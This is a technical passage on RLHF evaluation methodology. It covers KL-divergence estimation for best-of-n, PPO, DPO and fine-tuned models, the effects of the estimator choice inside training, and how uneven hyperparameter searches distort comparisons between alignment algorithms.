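The formula also overstates the KL for the Great Wall prompt. For best-of-4, it gives 0.64 nats, while the exact value, given earlier, is 0.41. As n grows, the true KL levels off at −ln p = 1.39 nats, where p is the reference policy's probability for the highest-reward response.

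KL can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues constructed a policy with five possible responses, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. With a few dozen draws, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best response, and KL stops rising. It rises again only when n is large enough for the best response to appear among the draws. At n = 1,000 the true KL is about 1.8 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

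The best-of-n formula has little error on long free-form answers. It is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. At n = 1,000, every response needs a probability well under one in a million. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half easily meets this condition, with a probability below 10⁻³⁰. Short factual answers are too probable to meet it. Using Google's Gemma 9B and a few hand-picked prompts, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around 20 draws for questions such as the capital of France. On a test set that mixes essay prompts with factual ones, the average error will be somewhere in between, and n alone isn't enough to calculate it.

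The error usually makes best-of-n look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues call published curves that use the formula "conservative", because the true curve of win rate against KL can only be as good or better. Correcting the error would slightly strengthen the finding by Gao and colleagues that best-of-n improves more per nat of KL than PPO does. But once overoptimization sets in and the true score is falling, the formula makes best-of-n look better than it is at high KL, because the fall begins at a lower KL than the chart shows.

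A better estimate takes little extra work. The researcher looks up ε, the probability that the reference policy gave to the response that won, and uses approximately

ln [ (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε ]

This is close to ln n for a rare response and close to −ln ε for a common one. It is almost one nat too high for rare responses, so the estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose includes a correction that returns it to the old formula for them. In the two-response example, the estimator gives the correct value of 0.69 at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that on average it never falls below the true KL. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture. The estimate can also be noisy when a rare response sometimes wins and sometimes isn't sampled.

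Sampling settings can cause a larger error than the best-of-n formula. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least p. Coste and colleagues list a top-p of 0.9 for generation outside PPO training. This setting removes up to a tenth of the probability at each token, which moves the policy by up to 0.105 nats per token, or up to 10.5 nats over 100 tokens. The best-of-n formula omits this shift because it measures KL divergence from the policy that generated the samples. If the best-of-n responses come from a truncated policy but the PPO model's KL is measured from the full one, the two methods have different reference policies.

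#### Models fine-tuned on best-of-n samples

RFT often trains a model to imitate best-of-n responses, and Beirami and colleagues mention several projects that distill best-of-n into a new model this way. The formula describes the distribution of the selected responses, so it may not hold for the fine-tuned model, which may have learned a different distribution.

Suppose the training data for the Great Wall prompt come from best-of-4, so 68% of the responses agree with the user. A model that learns this imperfectly and agrees 60% of the time has a KL of 0.27 nats. A model that trains for too many passes and agrees 95% of the time has a KL of 1.13 nats. The formula gives 0.64 for both. Fine-tuning can also change the style of the answers or the behavior on prompts outside the training set, and each change adds KL that is unrelated to n.

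Some forms of RFT don't use best-of-n as their target. If the trainers keep every correct answer and discard the rest, a model that imitated the kept answers perfectly would have a KL of −ln p, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of one in eight, that is 2.1 nats, however many answers the trainers drew. An RFT model's KL has to be measured the same way as a PPO or DPO model's.

### Estimating KL from samples

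KL is an average over everything the trained policy might write, and nobody can list all of that. But for any one response, both models can report its exact probability. So researchers draw responses from the trained policy, compute something from the two probabilities, and average. Call the trained policy p and the reference policy q, and let ℓ be the log-ratio ln(p/q) for a sampled response. The three common choices are

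k1 = ℓ

k2 = ½ ℓ²

k3 = ℓ + q/p − 1

The k1 estimator follows from the definition of KL. Its average over many samples is correct, but a small batch can give a negative estimate, even though true KL is never negative. Neither k2 nor k3 can go negative. The average of k2 is close to the KL only when the two policies are similar. k3 adds q/p − 1 to k1, and because the true average of that term is zero, k3 in theory has the same average as k1. John Schulman proposed k3 in a 2020 note as a way to reduce noise.

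*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) recommends a different approach, Rao-Blackwellization, named after a theorem in statistics. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. The k1 estimator uses only the probabilities of the picked token. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator uses the probabilities of all possible tokens to compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, then adds up the positions. The KL at each position still depends on the randomly sampled text before it, but not on which token is picked there. The resulting estimate is correct on average, never negative, and never noisier than k1.

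#### A worked case

Take a question that the reference policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. After training, the policy says "yes" 99.9% of the time, so p = (0.999, 0.001) and q = (0.5, 0.5). The true KL is

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.5) = 0.685 nats

For a "yes", k1 is 0.69 and k3 is 0.19. For a "no", k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493, because the reference policy's probability for "no" is 500 times the trained policy's. About 90% of batches of 100 samples don't include a "no".

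| Estimator | Batch with no "no" (90% of batches) | Batch with one "no" (9%) | Average over many batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.685 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 5.12 | 0.685 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

The k3 estimator is correct on average, but nine times out of ten its estimate is less than a third of the true KL, and in most other cases it is more than seven times the true value. It would need about 5,000 times as many samples as k1 to be equally precise. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator is exact here because the answer is a single token.

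When the policies are close, the ranking of k1 and k3 reverses. If training had only moved "yes" from 50% to 55%, k3 would be about 150 times less noisy than k1. This helps explain why k3 became popular for reinforcement learning, where the policy starts identical to the reference. But k3 becomes unreliable once the trained policy has almost stopped doing something the reference policy does often, which is a common aim of safety training.

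#### On a real model

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on the same kind of movie-review task as the DPO paper. They used DPO to train a GPT-2 model toward positive reviews, then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, which were the first two to eight tokens of a review. The KL came to 6.76 nats. They split the continuations into small batches to measure how much each estimator would vary with only one, five or ten continuations per prompt.

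| Estimator | Mean estimate | SD, 1 response per prompt | SD, 5 responses | SD, 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| k3 with a tuned correction | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The k3 estimator was about 16 times as noisy as k1. It did worst on the neutral and negative prompts, where the original GPT-2 would often have written a bad review and the trained model hardly ever did. When the trained model did write one, q/p became very large. The tuned version multiplies the extra term by a coefficient estimated from 1,000 samples. This removed the instability, but the tuned version still did no better than k1. Rao-Blackwellization helped about as much as doubling the number of samples.

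The k3 average was also half a nat too low, even with two million samples. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing q/p. Missing the rarest responses, as in the yes-or-no example, would also make the estimate too low.

Rao-Blackwellization adds little computation compared with running the model, as Amini and colleagues point out, but it requires holding probabilities for the whole vocabulary in memory at every position. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, consider this too much memory for models with large vocabularies. They compute KL exactly over the most likely tokens and sample one token to represent the rest, which keeps the estimate correct on average however many tokens are handled exactly.

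#### Two scales on one axis

Coste and colleagues measured KL with the formula for best-of-n and with the k2 estimator for PPO. They chose k2 because k1 is noisy and can go negative. Their best-of-n results stop at 8.4 nats, while their PPO charts run to 150.

For policies this far apart, k2 is a poor estimate of KL. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so k2 is at least half the square of the KL. The movie-review model, with its KL of 6.76, would have a k2 of at least 23. A k2 of 150 means a true KL of at most about 17 nats, if the log-ratio is for the whole response, as in their paper's formula. Best-of-n would need around 10⁶⁵ responses to reach a KL of 150 nats, but about 90 million to reach 17.

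Coste and colleagues warn that the two scales differ. The mismatch has little effect on their main finding, that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization, because they compared PPO runs with other PPO runs. But plotting their PPO and best-of-n numbers on one chart would make PPO look far less efficient in its use of KL than it was.

### What the estimator does inside training

PPO and GRPO also need a KL estimator during training, to compute the KL penalty. A poor choice of estimator can therefore change the policy that training produces, as well as the KL measured for the finished model.

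Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would reduce the penalty fastest. A change to the weights affects KL by altering both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. Standard software for computing gradients treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it captures only the change in the log-ratios.

With k1, that part is zero on average. Suppose the Great Wall policy agrees 70% of the time, and a single number controls how often it agrees. A k1 penalty in the loss lowers the log-probability of whatever the policy samples, so each agreeable response pushes that number down by 0.3 and each correction pushes it up by 0.7. The average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so the penalty doesn't restrain the policy on average, even though the KL estimate in the training log is good.

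Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found errors of this kind in several open-source projects and papers. Some other implementations handled each token separately and left out its effect on later tokens, which gives only part of the gradient. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) describes the odd position of k2, which is wrong as a measurement of KL but gives the correct gradient on average when code differentiates it. Zhang and Ba set out the whole pattern for a single token:

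| Estimator used in the loss | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | KL | zero |
| k2 | not KL | gradient of KL |
| k3 | KL | gradient of KL in the swapped order |

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as the PPO recipe described earlier does. The software then treats the penalty as part of the reward and adjusts how often the policy produces each response. This gives the correct gradient with k1 but not with k3. In the yes-or-no example, the k3 penalty (before multiplying by β) would be 493 for each "no" and 0.19 for each "yes". The policy would learn to avoid "no" even more, which would move it further from the reference policy, which says "no" half the time.

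We can calculate these differences exactly for the Great Wall prompt, keeping the reward of 1 for agreeing and setting β to 0.25. The table shows the policy that training would eventually converge to if each response were a single choice.

| KL penalty in the code | Probability of agreeing | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| k1, subtracted from the reward | 95% | 1.12 |
| k2, in the loss | 95% | 1.12 |
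| k3, in the loss | 83% | 0.73 |
| k1, in the loss | 100% | 1.39 |
| k3, subtracted from the reward | 100% | 1.39 |

A paper could describe any of these as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 0.25. The resulting models would agree with a mistaken user 83%, 95% or 100% of the time, and a reader might attribute the difference to the algorithm, the reward model or the data.

Practitioners often choose between k1 in the reward, which early work on human feedback used, and k3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular. The two behave similarly near the reference policy but very differently far from it. At 99.9% "yes" in the earlier example, k3 in the loss pulls the policy back about 70 times as hard as the true KL gradient does. Nearly all of that pull comes from the rare batches that contain a "no".

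#### Experiments with language models

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both estimators in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm simpler than PPO, so that little besides the penalty could explain the results.

With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at several settings, and when it was stable the results resembled training with no penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds noise even though its average is zero. With k3 in the reward, performance partly or completely collapsed at every β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on math and 19% on college physics, chemistry and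 biology. For Llama, it was 16% on math and 4% on the sciences.

The theory predicts the collapse and the missing penalty well. The advantage of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss is harder to interpret, because Shah and colleagues compared them at equal β rather than equal KL. Both did better at lower β, and the k3 models stayed closer to the reference policy, at least by KL with the two policies in swapped order. So k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it constrained the models more strongly at the same β. Sweeping β for each and plotting performance against KL would help show how much of the gap this explains.

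Zhang and Ba reach nearly the opposite recommendation for models that reason at length. A penalty on the whole response penalizes each token for all the drift that comes after it. If the policy opens with "Yes" and then writes a paragraph that the reference policy would never have written, the gradient discourages the "Yes" as well. A token-level penalty penalizes each token only for its own drift. Zhang and Ba argue that the whole-response penalty doesn't help over a long chain of reasoning, and that the penalty should go in the loss, one token at a time. Shah and colleagues tested a token-level penalty only with k3's swapped gradient, while Zhang and Ba use the correct gradient for each token, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

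Their method also penalizes the policy's distance from a running average of its own recent weights, which moves during training. With this change and their KL estimator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad math problems, against 50.8% with ordinary GRPO. But the penalty no longer limits drift from the original model, so anyone putting such a run on a matched-KL chart has to measure that drift separately.

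Even conventional PPO code doesn't quite penalize the KL that papers report. PPO saves time by taking several training steps on each batch of responses, so the responses come from a slightly older copy of the policy. Amini and colleagues show that the usual penalty in open-source libraries compares this older copy with the reference policy. On average, this penalty equals the true KL minus the KL between the current policy and the older copy. PPO's clipping rule keeps the subtracted KL small, so the problem is much milder than a penalty with no effect. In asynchronous training, where the responses can be many steps old, none of the four arrangements that Shah and colleagues tested gives the correct gradient.

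#### How noise moves the frontier

A KL penalty whose gradient is correct on average can still be noisy enough to affect the result. Amini and colleagues trained movie-review models with two gradients that are correct on average, one based on k1 and the other a Rao-Blackwellized version of it. Over five runs each, the k1 models varied widely in both reward and KL, while the Rao-Blackwellized ones consistently combined high reward with moderate KL.

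They then trained 18 models with each gradient, varying β from 0.01 to 0.1, and drew one reward–KL frontier for all 36. If the estimator made no difference, about half the points on the frontier should come from each group. Models trained with the Rao-Blackwellized gradient made up 76% of the points on the frontier and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. Both results were statistically significant.

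The two groups used the same algorithm, reward and stated objective. If they had been labeled "method A" and "method B", the chart would have looked like good evidence that B was better. Comparisons of PPO with DPO can have the same problem, because DPO computes its log-ratios on a fixed set of responses and doesn't need to estimate KL during training. A DPO curve above a PPO curve could partly reflect a noisy penalty in the PPO code. The experiment used a small model on an easy task, so the size of the effect in a modern chatbot is unknown.

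### What error on the KL axis does to a claimed win

Papers often report error bars for reward but not for KL. An error in KL moves a point horizontally on the plot of reward against KL, and where the curve is rising, this looks like a change in reward. If reward grows with the square root of KL, as in the σ√(2K) ceiling, then overstating KL by 10% makes a method look about 5% worse than it is.

If two methods truly lie on the same curve at about 6.76 nats, and each is measured with one response to each of 512 prompts, the KL error with k1 has a standard deviation of 2.4%. That is equivalent to 1.2% of the reward gain for each method and 1.7% for the difference between them, so a 2% lead could easily be noise, but a 10% lead could not. With k3, the standard deviation for the difference is nearly 30%, which is larger than most published gaps. These figures hold the prompts fixed. Using a different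 set of prompts, of the same size or smaller, would add more variation.

An error in measured KL distorts the comparison more where the curve of true score against KL is steeper. Near the peak, the curve is almost flat, so even a large error has little effect. The effect is largest at low KL, where the curve is steepest and where most best-of-n points lie.

More samples reduce random error, but they don't correct the bias from a formula that overstates best-of-n's KL or a k2 estimator that overstates PPO's. Such a bias shifts one method's whole curve but not the other's, so the resulting gap can look smooth, consistent and highly significant. Using one estimator for every trained model, and the corrected estimate for best-of-n, removes most of the bias.

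Drawing the frontier also adds a bias. A run gets onto the frontier by having a high reward for its KL, so runs whose KL was underestimated by chance are more likely to be there. A method with 30 runs on the chart has more chances of such an underestimate than a method with five. Researchers can check for this by sampling new responses from the models on the frontier and measuring their KL again. If a method's advantage came from underestimates, its new KL estimates will be higher.

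## Unequal hyperparameter search

The more runs researchers give a method, the more chances they have to find settings that suit it. These settings, called hyperparameters, are chosen before training and include β, the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights) and the batch size (how many responses go into each update). If a team tries 50 combinations for its new method and only the default for the old one, the result depends on how much the team tuned each method as well as on the methods themselves.

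Researchers can make such a comparison fairer by using identical settings for every method, giving each method the same number of trials, or searching until each method reaches its own optimum. The winner can depend on which approach they use. The table gives invented win rates against the SFT model for three methods.

| Learning rate | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 51% | 58% | 50% |
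| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 52% | 63% | 51% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 55% | 61% | 67% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 54% | 48% | 45% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% | 35% | 30% |

If every method uses 10⁻⁶, A wins with 60%. If every method gets three trials, at 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, B wins with 63%. If every method gets all six, C wins with 67%.

Using identical settings is usually the worst of the three rules, because the same value can have different effects in different methods. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned DPO and seven similar methods on the same chat data. The best β was 0.003 for DPO, 1 for another method and 0.0003 for two others, so any single value would have been far from the optimum for most of the methods.

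Giving each method the same number of trials is fairer, but the result still depends on which settings are tried, as it did for method C. To answer a question about the methods themselves, such as whether PPO causes flattery, researchers need to compare each method at its own optimum. Nobody can search every setting, so in practice this means tuning each method until further trials stop improving its results.

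Readers can check a hyperparameter search without extra runs by comparing the tuned model with the SFT model. With a learning rate of zero, every method returns the SFT model unchanged, so a method's best settings can't do worse than SFT on the measure used for tuning. If a paper reports a result well below SFT on that measure, the search missed better settings.

### How new settings changed the verdict on PPO

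In 2024, DPO often led academic benchmarks even though the best-known chatbots used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that the academic PPO runs had poor settings. They started with basic PPO and a batch of 64 responses, then made three changes in sequence.

They first normalized the advantages, the gaps between the rewards and the value model's predictions, by rescaling them in each batch to a standard spread, so that the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward. They next used a larger batch, 512 by default. Finally, they updated the reference policy slowly, as a moving average of the trained policy's weights.

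The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a dialogue task, scored by a separate reward model, and for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on programming problems of three difficulties. The programming figures are the share of problems solved within five attempts. Iterative DPO means several rounds of DPO, each on newly sampled and labeled responses.

| Model | Dialogue score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
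|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On the programming problems, the new settings reversed the ranking. Basic PPO solved about half as many introductory problems as iterative DPO, while the final version solved 10 percentage points more than iterative DPO. Researchers who tested only basic PPO could have concluded from accurate numbers that DPO was better at code. On dialogue, basic PPO already beat both iterative DPO and ordinary DPO, which scored 0.611, so PPO's lead there didn't depend on the new settings.

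Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the biggest benefit, although in their figures it added 4 points on introductory problems and normalization added 20. Normalization mostly recovered the performance lost under basic PPO, while the larger batch raised the model's score above SFT's.

Xu and colleagues ran a much narrower search for DPO. For their main results, they kept its β at 0.1 and its learning rate at 10⁻⁶, and varied only the batch size. In a side experiment, they tried β at 0.05 and 0.2, which hardly changed the results. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues later tuned DPO on chat data for three models, the best β was 0.01 or lower each time. On the code tasks, Xu and colleagues also trained PPO for 16 passes and chose the final model from saved checkpoints by its score on validation problems. They trained DPO for one pass, because its performance got worse.

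On a harder set of contest problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO solved 22.4%, and DPO, which started from the SFT model, solved none. A learning rate of zero would have kept the SFT model's 15.2%, so 0% can't be the best that DPO could do. Xu and colleagues observe that the DPO model was writing meaningless code. Hyperparameters may not be the only cause of the gap, since DPO learned from programs in the dataset and PPO from programs it generated itself. PPO's moving reference also loosens its limit on drift from the SFT model, and the comparison did not hold KL equal. The experiments are good evidence that earlier tests had underrated PPO, but weaker evidence about how a well-tuned DPO would compare with it.

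### How much DPO depends on its settings

DPO has a reputation for being simple, so a team comparing it with another algorithm may feel safe using a standard configuration. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much the choice of configuration matters. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. At every size they tried nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β, then added more where the results looked promising, for a total of 18 at 4 billion parameters. They tested the models on four chat benchmarks judged by another model and on seven tests with fixed answers or rules, in subjects such as science and math. These experiments, along with some on Llama models, took nearly 12,000 hours of H100 GPU time.

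The best and worst settings for the 4-billion-parameter model were about 295 Elo points apart. On this rating scale, which comes from chess, a 295-point gap means that the better model wins 84.5% of the time. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, which is a 73.3% win rate. The choice of settings therefore mattered more than whether to use DPO, and the worst settings left the model below SFT. A paper could compare a new method with badly configured DPO and report a large improvement.

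Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with only one random seed, so some of the 295-point gap is luck, but probably not most of it. The gap is between the highest and lowest scores in a grid of 16 settings. If all 16 had been equally good, the expected gap would be about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. To produce a gap of 295 Elo points, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 84 points, almost half of DPO's gain.

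#### Validation loss

Choosing the setting with the lowest DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training takes the least compute, but it worked badly when Mahadik and colleagues tested it. They scored each setting by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. The setting with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed tests. For the smallest model, it was the worst setting in the grid for chat.

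Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss. The Great Wall policy agrees 70% of the time and gives each correction 10% of the time. On a pair in which the rater preferred the agreeable response, the gap between its log-ratios is 1.95. The DPO loss on that pair is 0.683 with β at 0.01 and 0.655 with β at 0.04, even though the policy is the same. Selecting β by validation loss would count this difference as a difference in quality.

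Even with β fixed, the loss did not reliably predict benchmark results. The rank correlation between lower loss and better results ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. DPO's loss measures how well a policy ranks two given responses, and a policy can improve at this without generating better responses.

#### Borrowed settings and moving optima

Researchers often copy hyperparameters from a similar model or an earlier paper. On the average of all benchmarks, the best of the nine shared settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter one. Similarly, at both 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for one preference dataset was the worst for the other. Using published hyperparameters is therefore weak evidence that a baseline was well tuned.

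The best settings also depend on the measure. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and ten times that for the fixed tests. Researchers comparing each method at its best need to name the measure before they search. Otherwise they can tune DPO for math and then compare it with PPO on chat.

At every size, the setting with the best average across all benchmarks used a β of 0.01, the lowest value in the main grid, so the true optimum may be lower. This is consistent with Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that a β of 0.003 was best for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although they used a different model and different data.

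A better search need not take much more compute. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked the settings after 30% of training, the correlation with the final ranking was between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on the model's size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end. Running nine settings to 30% and finishing only the best one takes about as much compute as 3.4 full runs. The correlation was weakest for the largest model, so keeping two or three candidates would be safer for that model.

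### The best of many noisy runs

A more thorough search also inflates the best score. A run's score reflects the quality of its settings plus noise from the random seed, the test prompts and the judge. The run with the highest score usually benefited from that noise. Even if every setting is equally good, the best score will be above the average, and the gap grows with the number of runs. The table shows the size of this selection effect when the noise is normally distributed and independent across runs.

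| Number of equally good runs | Expected lead of the best over the true mean, in standard deviations | Lead if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 points |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3.0 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 points |

A method with 27 runs would appear to beat an equally good method with nine runs by one point, and an equally good baseline with a single run by four points. Each of the 36 runs in the first comparison is equally likely to have the highest score, so the method with 27 runs would win 75% of the time. Against the single-run baseline, it would win 96% of the time.

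The effect is smaller in a real grid, where some settings are much worse than others. If one setting is far ahead, luck rarely changes the winner and adds little to its score. The size of the effect depends roughly on how many settings are close to the top. A larger search also finds settings that are truly better, so part of its advantage is real, but the best score alone doesn't show how much.

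Researchers can reduce the selection effect by choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another. A model that scored well on the first set by chance has no such advantage on the second. A lucky training seed still improves the reported result, because it produces a model that really is better than others with the same settings.

Suppose that training and the choice of validation prompts each add noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, for a combined 2.8. The best of nine equally good runs will score about 4.2 points above their true mean on the validation prompts. On new prompts, the same model will still score about 2.1 points above it, so held-out prompts remove only half of the bias. Removing the rest requires retraining with the winning settings and new seeds, after which the lead disappears on average.

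### Eight methods under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether DPO and related algorithms still differ after careful tuning. Two of these algorithms, ORPO and ASFT, were hard to compare with the others because they are trained differently. DPO starts from an SFT model, whereas ORPO and ASFT start from the base model and add the SFT loss and the preference loss together in one stage, with no reference policy and no β. If DPO beats ORPO, the reason may be DPO's separate SFT stage.

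The team gave ORPO and ASFT a separate SFT stage and dropped the SFT loss from the stage that followed. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares the model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model and the score is corrected for the advantage of longer answers. ORPO rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT from 14.5% to 16.4%. DPO scored 23.4%, so ORPO was almost nine points behind it under ORPO's original recipe and about level when both used the same recipe.

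They then added a β to both losses to scale the scores that each loss compares. On a summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter model, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points to 87.2% and ORPO's by 7.0 points to 90.2%, compared with 91.2% for DPO. On chat with the larger model, the gains were 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO. ASFT's best β for summarization was 0.001, a fiftieth of the lowest value on its standard grid, and the team found it only because they extended the search.

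The plan for the main comparison included at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. The next table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The number of settings comes from the grids listed in the paper.

| Method | Type of loss | Settings | Best score | Mean of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.25% | 25.67% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.18% | 27.07% |
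| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.65% | 26.99% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.82% | 26.16% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.21% | 22.51% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.19% | 22.75% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.15% | 22.52% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.82% | 20.26% |

A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. After tuning, all four pairwise methods still beat all four pointwise ones, by 5.1 points on average. None of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four produces a larger gap, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

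The pairwise methods' scores span 1.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. So ORPO's first place in this table is not good evidence that it beats DPO.

The search wasn't quite equal. SimPO was tried at only one learning rate at this model size, and DPO and IPO at three, because the team had already seen their results get worse at lower rates. The pairwise methods had 67 settings and the pointwise methods had 112. Picking the best of more settings would have favored the pointwise methods, but they still lost. Each score in the table is also the highest in its grid on the same test used to choose the settings, so all the scores are probably a little too high. The same two groups separated again on MT-Bench, a separate set of chat questions with a different judge.

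The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods appeared only in some settings. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was half a point on AlpacaEval 2, and on summarization nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons. The gap was present again with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On math problems with checkable answers, the two groups were close with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods averaged between 31.5% and 32.8% correct, and the pointwise methods between 30.8% and 31.0%.

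Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that the gap arises because ASFT uses up capacity on pairs the model already ranks correctly, leaving less for harder pairs. Suppose a model gives the chosen response a score of 1 and the rejected response −1. Adding 2 to both scores doesn't change a pairwise loss, because the difference between them is still 2. But ASFT's loss rises from 0.63 to 1.36, since the rejected response now has a positive score. Training then pushes the rejected score down hard and the chosen score up a little further, although the model already ranks the pair correctly. In experiments with tiny networks, the gap appeared when the data gave some prompts higher scores overall and the network was neither too small nor too large. This fits the pattern in the language models but doesn't prove that they behave the same way.

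#### Tuned methods at equal KL

The team also used these sweeps to plot quality against KL. For each β, they kept the learning rate that gave the best quality and measured that model's KL. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods reached higher quality, but the two groups' confidence intervals overlapped. On the two tasks with the smaller model, the groups were not clearly separated. The plots are therefore weaker evidence for a gap than the comparison of best scores.

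The team tuned each method for quality at every β without controlling the KL, so each point on such a chart shows the KL of the best run. A stricter test would set several levels of KL and tune each method within each level. ORPO and ASFT would be awkward to include at the low end, because their losses have no reference policy and a high β doesn't bring them back to a KL of zero. The KL figures also come from responses sampled at a temperature of 0.9 from the 40 most likely tokens, which is a slightly different distribution from the policy itself. All eight methods had the same sampling settings, so this probably affects the comparison between methods less than the KL figures themselves.

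### Equal grids with unequal coverage

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) applied the rule of equal trials on a much larger scale, comparing 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The three test conditions were summarization with a learned reward, summarization with a rule-based reward, and dialogue with a learned reward. Each algorithm had three hyperparameters with three values each, or 27 combinations. All the algorithms shared two of these hyperparameters, the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty, while the third depended on the algorithm. The team reports more than 3,500 training runs. The grid accounts for at most 1,377 across all three conditions, so the total must include repeats or other experiments.

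DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simpler relative of PPO) and training on best-of-n samples performed best. PPO was in the middle, with win rates over SFT between 54% and 59%, compared with 63% to 75% for GRPO. Each rate comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so differences of a few points between algorithms could easily be noise. The team picked the settings mainly by reward and by overlap with human-written summaries before computing the win rates, so the selection effect on the win rates should have been fairly small.

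The larger concern is where the grid lay. According to the paper's description, the learning rates were 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Its table of best settings has 48 entries, for 16 algorithms in three conditions:

| Learning rate of the winner | Number of winners |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 33 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

Nine of the 48 winning configurations used a learning rate that is missing from the description, so the actual search must have differed from the stated one. More importantly, 33 of the 48 used the lowest rate in the grid. Their optimal rates may be lower still, and some algorithms may have been further from their optimum than others. The highest rate, which took up about a third of the trials, never won.

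The stated grid also had large steps. In their main comparison of tuned methods on chat and summarization, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. An optimum at 3 × 10⁻⁷ would fall between two neighboring points of the stated grid, as method C's does in the invented table.

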